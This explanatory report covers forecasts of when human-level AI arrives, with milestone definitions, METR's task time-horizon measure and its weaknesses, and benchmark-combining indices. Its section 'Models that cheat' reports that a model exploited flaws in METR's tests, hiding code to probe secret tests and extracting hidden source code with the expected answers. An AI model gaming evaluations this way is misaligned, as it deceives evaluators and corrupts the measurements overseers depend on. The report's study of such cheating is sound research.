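# Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive: the indicators, and what such research is worth

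## What counts as human-level AI, and what is an indicator of its arrival?

Research on AI timelines usually tries to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans do, at least as well as they do it. The question is nearly as old as the field. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie put it to British and American computer scientists, and almost all of them thought it would take more than twenty years, according to a 2016 review that Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy. AI companies, academics, professional forecasters and small research groups now publish estimates, with dates ranging from 2027 into the next century. Part of that spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but a surprising amount comes from people answering different questions.

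### How AI models are made

Most of these systems are large language models. Such a model turns input text into output text using a huge number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training finds good values for them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The training program then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a person or a program grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make successful kinds of attempt more common.

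Developers can also get more out of a model after training by letting it work longer on each problem (test-time compute) or by wrapping it in software that lets it use tools and work through many steps (an agent scaffold). In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) listed pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and scaffolding as the four drivers of progress, and judged in October 2026 that all four were still working.

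All four consume compute, the arithmetic that specialised chips carry out in data centres. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For pretraining, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Better methods reach the same performance with fewer operations, and researchers use the term effective compute for a measure that counts both. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes compute as well, every time anyone uses it. That is why many definitions of human-level AI include a limit on cost.

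### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best-known name for the goal, and the least settled. One definition covers systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, traces it to a 1997 discussion of international security. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed five levels instead of a single threshold, from the standard of unskilled people to beyond that of every skilled person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes the term as a constantly moving goalpost and sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Around the start of 2026 the commentator Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude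 Opus 4.5 was basically AGI already. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed but didn't think this was the most interesting argument to have, and she tries to avoid the term.

A forecast of human-level AI needs a detailed definition if people are to check it later. Muehlhauser started from "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which an earlier survey had defined as AI that can do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. His version is a machine that performs as well as the median worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. All these numbers can be adjusted. Someone interested in the job market might prefer 70% of occupations at human cost. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a handful of occupations, such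 as AI research, computer security and negotiation, raise the standard to the 90th-percentile worker, and ignore cost. People with the same beliefs about the technology could therefore give quite different dates because they use different definitions.

In the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used a much stricter definition of HLMI, now the usual one, under which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about full automation of labour, the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The respondents' combined median was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* points out that if HLMI exists, full automation should be close, if it hasn't already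 happened. Convergence Analysis suspects that the word "automation" led people to imagine machines actually taking over the jobs, even though the survey told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. A gap of almost seventy years between two such similar questions is hard to explain by respondents' beliefs about AI.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of experts and forecasters, uses a definition that excludes physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. An AI accountant that beat 95% of accountants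 at three times their price would therefore pass LEAP's test for accounting but fail the HLMI test, because it costs more than human workers. The system is compared with professionals' performance in 2025, so the bar doesn't rise as they get better with AI. The institute counts AGI as having arrived once more than half the panel agrees that it exists. In an earlier tournament, it relied on the opinion of one philosopher, Nick Bostrom.

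Transformative AI is a milestone defined by its potential consequences. It means AI capable of changing society at least as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, so even a system sitting unused in a laboratory could qualify. The definition doesn't include a list of tasks to test a system on, and in principle AI could be transformative while still worse than people at many things.

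The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has mostly dropped the term AGI in favour of narrower milestones, several of which concern work inside AI companies. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and later updates include three of these. An Automated Coder (AC) is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. This requires both coding ability and what the group calls research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of intellectual work. The first two matter because AI that does AI research could bring the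 third much sooner.

| Milestone | Work covered | Standard | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers, unaided | Cheaper than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Machines could be built that do it better | Cheaper than human workers |
| AGI as LEAP defines it | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Five times human labour |
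| Transformative AI | Unspecified | Could change society as much as the industrial revolution did | None |
| Automated Coder | Coding at an AI company | Matches the entire human coding staff working without AI | 5% of the company's compute |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI research, coding included | Matches a staff made up of top researchers | 1% of the company's compute, and 5% for coding |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks (in the group's model, 95% of US remote jobs) | At least as good as top experts | Half of US AI compute must suffice for any tenth of those jobs |

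The effect on dates is easiest to see when the same people forecast more than one milestone. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected SAR to arrive in 2027 but put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65% (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). A reader who saw these forecasts in separate articles might well think they came from people who disagreed.

Definitions don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts, though. LEAP's AGI and TED-AI cover much the same work, and TED-AI if anything requires more skill, but the median LEAP expert still said 2050. Most of the gap must be disagreement about the world, or about evidence that came out after the panel answered in the spring.

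The term "human-level" is also slightly misleading. Muehlhauser noted that by the time AI reaches human performance at the last occupation on a list, it will probably be vastly superhuman at many or most of the others. Its range of abilities at that point may be nothing like a person's.

Cotra responds that the choice of milestone should depend on what one wants to know. She wants to know whether AI could take over the world, so she forecasts a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots they depend on, that could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. Unlike transformative AI, this milestone requires deployment as well as ability. In early 2026, she thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

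### What a forecast states

A forecast date such as "2032" is shorthand for a probability distribution, which gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each year. The median is the year at which that probability reaches 50%, so the forecaster thinks earlier and later arrival equally likely. The 10th percentile is the year at which it reaches 10%. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10th percentile of mid-2027 for the Automated Coder, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. (He has since moved to earlier dates.) The first two figures are five years apart and the last two more than fifty. Such lopsidedness is typical, because progress can stall for a long time but the milestone cannot arrive before today. Somebody deciding whether to prepare now should probably care more about the 2027 date than the 2032 one, since a one-in-ten chance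 of something this large is enough reason to act.

The mode, or most likely single year, can also differ from the median. *AI 2027* is named after the modal year of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that his median had already moved to 2028 by publication. Other members of the team had even later medians. Many readers mistook the title for the team's central estimate.

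In the AI researcher surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts turn these answers into a distribution. They fit a continuous curve to each person's three points, then combine the curves into one. Both steps involve judgement, so the headline year depends partly on the analyst's choices.

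These forecasts are also conditional. LEAP's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying that by the 50% chance implied by the median gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and moves the unconditional median to somewhere in the later 2050s. This is approximate, because medians across a panel don't multiply exactly. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments agreed to slow AI down and SAR came in 2035, that would not count against the forecasts.

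### What makes a good indicator

An indicator is a quantity that people can measure now and whose value or trend should change their estimate of when the milestone arrives. Ideally, it also changes before the milestone is reached, has a known link to the milestone, and has a threshold value at which the milestone has arrived. Few AI indicators have all three of these properties, and they most often lack the threshold.

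An indicator can be hard to measure because the data are private. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, says the most important question is probably how much AI is accelerating AI research, but sets it aside because people outside the leading companies might not be able to see the answer. Indicators that depend on adoption lag behind the technology. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, so national productivity figures could look ordinary well after the relevant AI exists.

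Intuition has been least reliable in judging how an indicator is linked to HLMI. Chess once seemed a fair proxy for thinking, but the programs that beat the world champion did so by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and they could do nothing else. Modern benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which developers score their models) are far broader, but it is still hard to tell what a high score implies about HLMI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that they had predicted the year's progress about equally well. If both groups expect much the same near-term results, those results can't do much to settle their disagreement about the date, which comes from different views of what a high score implies.

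An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a given success rate. The AI Futures Project conceded in August 2026 that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Kokotajlo had earlier wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years. That 1,200-fold range is only about ten doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, as it had been doing shortly before he wrote, ten doublings take less than three and a half years. A vague threshold is therefore tolerable if steady exponential growth continues, but the calculation is worthless if growth slows or no finite horizon is enough.

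By contrast, coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, has a reasonably clear threshold but an unclear current value. The group's estimates of the uplift that would correspond to an Automated Coder were fairly close, at 20 and 32 times. Its evidence on engineers' uplift at the time ranged from 1.04 times, in a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downwards, to 4 times, in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

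Indicators can measure the inputs to AI development, the abilities of the models, or the models' effects. Inputs include chips, money and researchers, and the 2025 essay suggests watching whether spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically. Inputs change early and are often publicly documented, but heavy spending can still produce disappointing models, so inputs are only loosely linked to any milestone. Ability is measured mostly through tests, which are closer to what the definitions describe but have the weaknesses just mentioned. Effects include revenue, productivity and the spread of AI beyond its early adopters. Revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score because customers are paying for real work, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing capacity a company has to sell, and nobody knows what level of revenue would amount to AGI. Uplift in AI research belongs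 to two of these categories, because it is an effect of the current models and an input to the next ones.

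## How long a task can AI complete, and how fast is that growing?

METR's time horizon has probably influenced forecasts of human-level AI more than any other test of AI ability. Most benchmarks produce a percentage, which is hard to relate to anything outside the benchmark. METR expresses a model's ability as an amount of human work, so people who know nothing about the tests can understand a figure of five hours and ask when it will become a month or a year. Several forecasting models use the time horizon as an input to predict when human-level AI will arrive. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit METR's chart with helping to start the campaign for slowing AI development.

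### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from less than a minute of work to about thirty hours. Each has written instructions, such as to implement a function or train a classifier, and a program that scores the result.

To measure how long the tasks take people, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do them as quickly as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

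METR then puts the AI model in an agent scaffold and runs it six times on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The time the AI takes doesn't affect the result, though it is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the AI can work unattended for two hours.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If t is the human time for a task and p the probability that the AI succeeds, the curve is

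ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t.

Here α reflects the model's general ability, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

That factor can be large. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes but its 80% horizon at only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The ratio of 5.5 implies a β of about 0.57, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.8. Extending the same curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of roughly half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The gap hasn't closed in later models.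 For Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the newsletter Every reported a 50% horizon of more than 16 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over three.

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of completing any one of them may be far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency throughout METR's data. In 83% of cases, an AI's repeated runs at a task all had the same outcome, compared with the roughly 60% that the fitted curve would predict if the runs were independent. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks a model can do, so trying again often won't help.

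### The trend since 2019

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the longest horizon among the models of the day had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the January 2026 revision, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The table gives some of the results, along with a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. (METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so the January figures aren't final.)

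| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

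The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, or about seven months, though METR hadn't re-estimated the oldest models. From 2023 onwards it was 131 days, down from 165 on the old tasks, and from 2024 onwards it was 89 days. The revision caused part of this apparent acceleration. On the new tasks, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. METR concluded that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

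The new figure does not independently confirm the old one, because the two versions share data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) finds 155 tasks and 1,707 runs in common. Still, both versions show faster growth in recent years than over the whole period.

By May 2026 the best models were too good for this set of tasks. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It included more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon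 was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. A forum post from early 2026, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, accepted the faster rate but predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. The reasoning is presumably that companies could multiply a small reinforcement learning budget very quickly, but can't keep doing so once it is a large part of the total. The November figures don't show such a slowdown yet.

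METR's 2025 paper compared an exponential trend with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which grows ever faster and reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth levelling off, and without one the data can't determine where the ceiling would be. This is a good reason to leave a ceiling off the chart, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

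### Extending the trend to a working year

The time needed to reach a given horizon is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. Suppose the best models have a horizon of 40 hours and the target is a working year of 2,000 hours. That is 50 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 5.6 times (log₂ 50). Starting from November 2026, this would take 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, until the middle of 2028. At seven months per doubling, it would take 40 months, until early 2030.

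An error in the starting point makes less difference. If the true horizon in November was 20 hours, the target is one doubling further away, which adds 3.6 to seven months. Requiring 80% reliability has a larger effect. If the 80% horizon stays about 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, it will reach 2,000 hours about two and a half doublings later. On the fast trend, that would be in the first half of 2029.

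*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend in the same way to a working week, month and year. It gets a range of dates by resampling the models 10,000 times and fitting a new line each time. The range accounts for which models happen to be in the data but, as the paper acknowledges, not for uncertainty about METR's tasks. The paper calls its dates extrapolations, not forecasts of when AI will replace software products. The same caution applies to the dates above, and there are several reasons to doubt that a 2,000-hour horizon on METR's scale would mean what it appears to mean.

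### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, METR needs tasks the model often fails. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the set longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least once and four reliably. With so few failures, the data fit a horizon of one day almost as well as one of two days, and the confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. This 12-fold range equals 3.6 doublings, or about thirteen months of progress at the latest rate.

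Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but she still thinks the result was informative. In January she guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March she thought it implausible that models would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at that point. She seems right that the result was informative. Wide error bars make it hard to rank the newest models, but a model that solves most of the hardest available tasks has clearly improved on one that could not.

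In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The longer tasks in the November update raise that limit, but Faisal reports that most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates. So METR now has tasks hard enough for the models to fail, but is much less certain how long they would take a person. Measuring those times instead would mean paying several engineers to spend a week or more on each task.

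Errors in the human completion times affect estimates of AI time horizons much more than estimates of how fast those horizons are growing. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed times. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. This is expected, because multiplying all the human times by the same number changes every model's horizon by the same proportion and leaves the growth rate unchanged.

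An error in the task times can change the slope only if it varies with task length. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, though METR's public data are not enough to test this. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an average professional would need, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows. Estimated times, which are more common among the long tasks, could introduce an error in either direction. The doubling time is therefore better established for 2023–2025 than for the months since.

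### Models that cheat

A model can also get a high score from METR's scoring programs by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, then several people review them and rescore them where necessary.

This became a serious problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR warned that the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

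There is no obviously correct way to score a run in which a model cheats. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have completed the task honestly if there had been no shortcut. Dropping the run may leave an unrepresentative set of tasks. METR adds that the wording of its prompts can affect how often a model cheats. These choices hardly affected the trend when cheating was rare, but they matter more if newer models cheat more often.

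### Is a task that takes ten times as long ten times as hard?

To fit its curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks would require as much improvement as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, a family of statistical methods developed for school and aptitude tests, which estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker at the same time. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve fitted to the data, the same for all the AIs.

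The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Within that range, longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones, so a model that can do the 2-minute tasks can nearly do the 30-minute tasks. METR's chart shows the same step as almost four doublings in task length. Nguyen and Fithian's fits also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's method did on all twelve measures they used, although the advantage is too uncertain to establish for most of the AIs individually.

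The correction is small for current forecasts. It mainly affects GPT-4-era models, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the two methods nearly agree for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each AI's general ability without converting anything into human time, and found that these estimates, once rescaled, almost exactly match METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on these tasks, even where "minutes of human work" describes it poorly.

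The flat stretch is a bigger problem for long extrapolations. Nobody knew about it until there were many tasks and many models on both sides of it, and nothing rules out another between 40 and 2,000 hours. In a flat stretch, a modest improvement in ability would raise the time horizon sharply. If difficulty instead rose steeply, the trend would seem to stall while models kept improving at the same pace. Either would make the worked example's 20 months wrong, even if AI improved exactly as expected.

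### Clean tasks and messy work

The most common objection to the time horizon is that METR's tasks are unlike real work. METR rated its tasks on sixteen "messiness" factors, meant to capture how they differ from hard real-world tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the average score is 3.2 out of 16 and no task scores above 8. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's main finding should have been its results on the messier half of the tasks. In the original data, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the tasks in that half that take people at least a minute.

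METR largely agrees about the level. It advises people to think of a two-hour task as what a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours, because someone familiar with the project might well be quicker. It says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and goals that a program cannot score. In a follow-up study, METR found that performance fell substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph".

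METR defends its measure by pointing to the trend. When it measured horizons in other domains, it found similar exponential growth from different starting levels. If messiness shortens the horizon by a constant factor, say ten, then messy work is a few doublings behind and the trend still helps predict when AI will be able to do it. But on video understanding, METR found only a weak relationship between how long a task takes people and whether AI succeeds, and Nguyen and Fithian cite another study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon isn't a useful measure where that relationship is weak.

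In the November update, METR tried to measure some of the missing skills directly, with tasks that require judgment. One was to design a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America, following MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR's own assessment was milder, describing the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". Both accounts can be true only if the bar was somewhat lower than METR's standard for adopting an evaluation. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

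These results show progress at a skill that AI research needs, but there are too few such tasks to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work that is hard to verify to remain difficult to establish. Developers can apply reinforcement learning most easily to tasks where a program can check the answer, and those tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. The measured trend could therefore overstate progress on tasks that are harder to check.

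Some evidence from inside AI companies suggests that models have shorter time horizons on real work than on METR's tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models do less well on tasks its employees give them than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap using internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, he found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times longer for the same models.

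A constant 33-fold discount would delay the forecast by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the latest rate, without refuting it. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing. Between June and October, he says, OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly than the METR-based extrapolation. If that continued, the doubling time would be wrong for real work, and no fixed discount would correct the forecast.

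These ratios may be unreliable for several reasons. Naam converted the models' scores on a general capability index into horizons instead of using horizons that METR had measured, so errors in the conversion affect his result. Critics also objected that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth of them were, even a perfect model would barely reach the 80% threshold. Four months is also a short period, and employees may hand over messier work as models improve. Even so, his comparison uses the kind of work that forecasters care about, and a gap this large is unlikely to come entirely from flaws in the method.

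### Is there such a thing as a year-long task?

The last problem is deciding what counts as a single task. METR requires a task to be a coherent piece of work that people can't trivially split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

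Cotra doubts that many long tasks are indivisible. Several people could not usefully share the work of fixing one failing test, since each step depends on the one before. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to split, although the parts still affect one another. For a month's work, it may help to write a plan and divide up the pieces, and organisations nearly always divide projects that take years of labour. She suggests that many large software projects are really "a bunch of few-week tasks". A mathematician's year of work on one conjecture may be an exception.

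If all long work were like this, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some copies would split up and manage the work, others would carry out the pieces, and written records would mean that no copy had to remember the whole project. The target would then be 80 hours rather than the 2,000 in the worked example. That is one doubling from 40 hours, although reliability requires a success rate much higher than 50%.

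Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that their task lists don't capture, and dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. But AI agents are cheap, and they could keep far more thorough records than a human team would tolerate. She expects the approach to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. There was already some evidence in early 2026, when agents wrote a C compiler and a web browser from very precise specifications. Either would have taken a person weeks or months, much longer than the agents' measured horizons.

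One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the hours one person would need working alone. A project that many people can divide among themselves would then count as short, however many hours of labour it takes. The horizon would grow more slowly on this scale if AI's recent gains came largely from long but divisible work. Forecasters would also have to choose a new threshold for human-level AI.

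## Can test scores be combined into one measure of progress?

Besides METR's results, forecasters can use the scores that developers publish on dozens of other benchmarks, which cover more subjects and cost almost nothing to collect. But a single benchmark rarely stays useful for long enough to show a lasting trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score close to the maximum.

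Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, in a paper of the same name, the best model scored 8%. By April 2026 the leading score was 44.7% (Timothy Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, but it could use tools, which may account for part of this increase.

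The best score on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023, but had reached only 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting it. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Anyone who measured progress by MMLU would have wrongly concluded that AI almost stopped improving in 2023.

New tests have the opposite problem, because weak and middling models all score close to zero. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, could not have shown that GPT-2 was better than the first GPT. It isn't much use for comparing the newest models either, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement in September 2026 reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

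### Putting different tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined these short-lived tests into one long record. They gave each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's score on the benchmark should then be

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. This is a form of item-response theory that treats each benchmark as a single question. Nguyen and Fithian applied item-response theory to METR's individual tasks.

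The formula also shows why raw percentages are misleading. If it holds for Humanity's Last Exam, the rise from 8% to 74.2% was a gain of about 3.5 in α(C − D). An equal gain in ability before that would have raised the score from 0.3% to 8%, and another now would raise it from 74.2% to 99%. The three equal gains would add about 8, 66 and 25 percentage points.

Suppose model A has taken only WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and scored 39%. Model B has taken only ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and scored 72%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives both benchmarks a difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Rearranging the formula gives each model's ability:

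C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α.

For A this is 145.4 − 0.45/0.08, or about 140, and for B it is 145.4 + 0.94/0.21, or about 150. B is about ten points ahead, and we can use the formula to estimate the two missing scores.

| | Ability | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 140 | 39% (measured) | 25% (predicted) |
| Model B | 150 | 59% (predicted) | 72% (measured) |

The same gap in ability changes the score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. A benchmark whose scores rise steeply with ability, such as ARC-AGI, separates models of similar ability well but saturates sooner.

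In practice nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. This works only if enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests. If no overlap connected the two benchmarks in the example, one could add 20 points to both B's ability and ARC-AGI's difficulty without changing any predicted score. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

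The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius. Epoch AI maintains a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in the original paper, which used a different zero and unit.

Ho and colleagues found that their scores rose fairly steadily over time. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so this rise was not built into the scores. The scores also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

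A single number still hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index in autumn 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On the software engineering version, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Astra scored 170 on the maths version, which means it did as well on maths tests as would be expected of a model with an overall score of 170. But Epoch AI rescales these specialised indices to match the general one, so comparing their growth can't show whether AI is improving faster at maths than at software engineering.

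### Has progress sped up?

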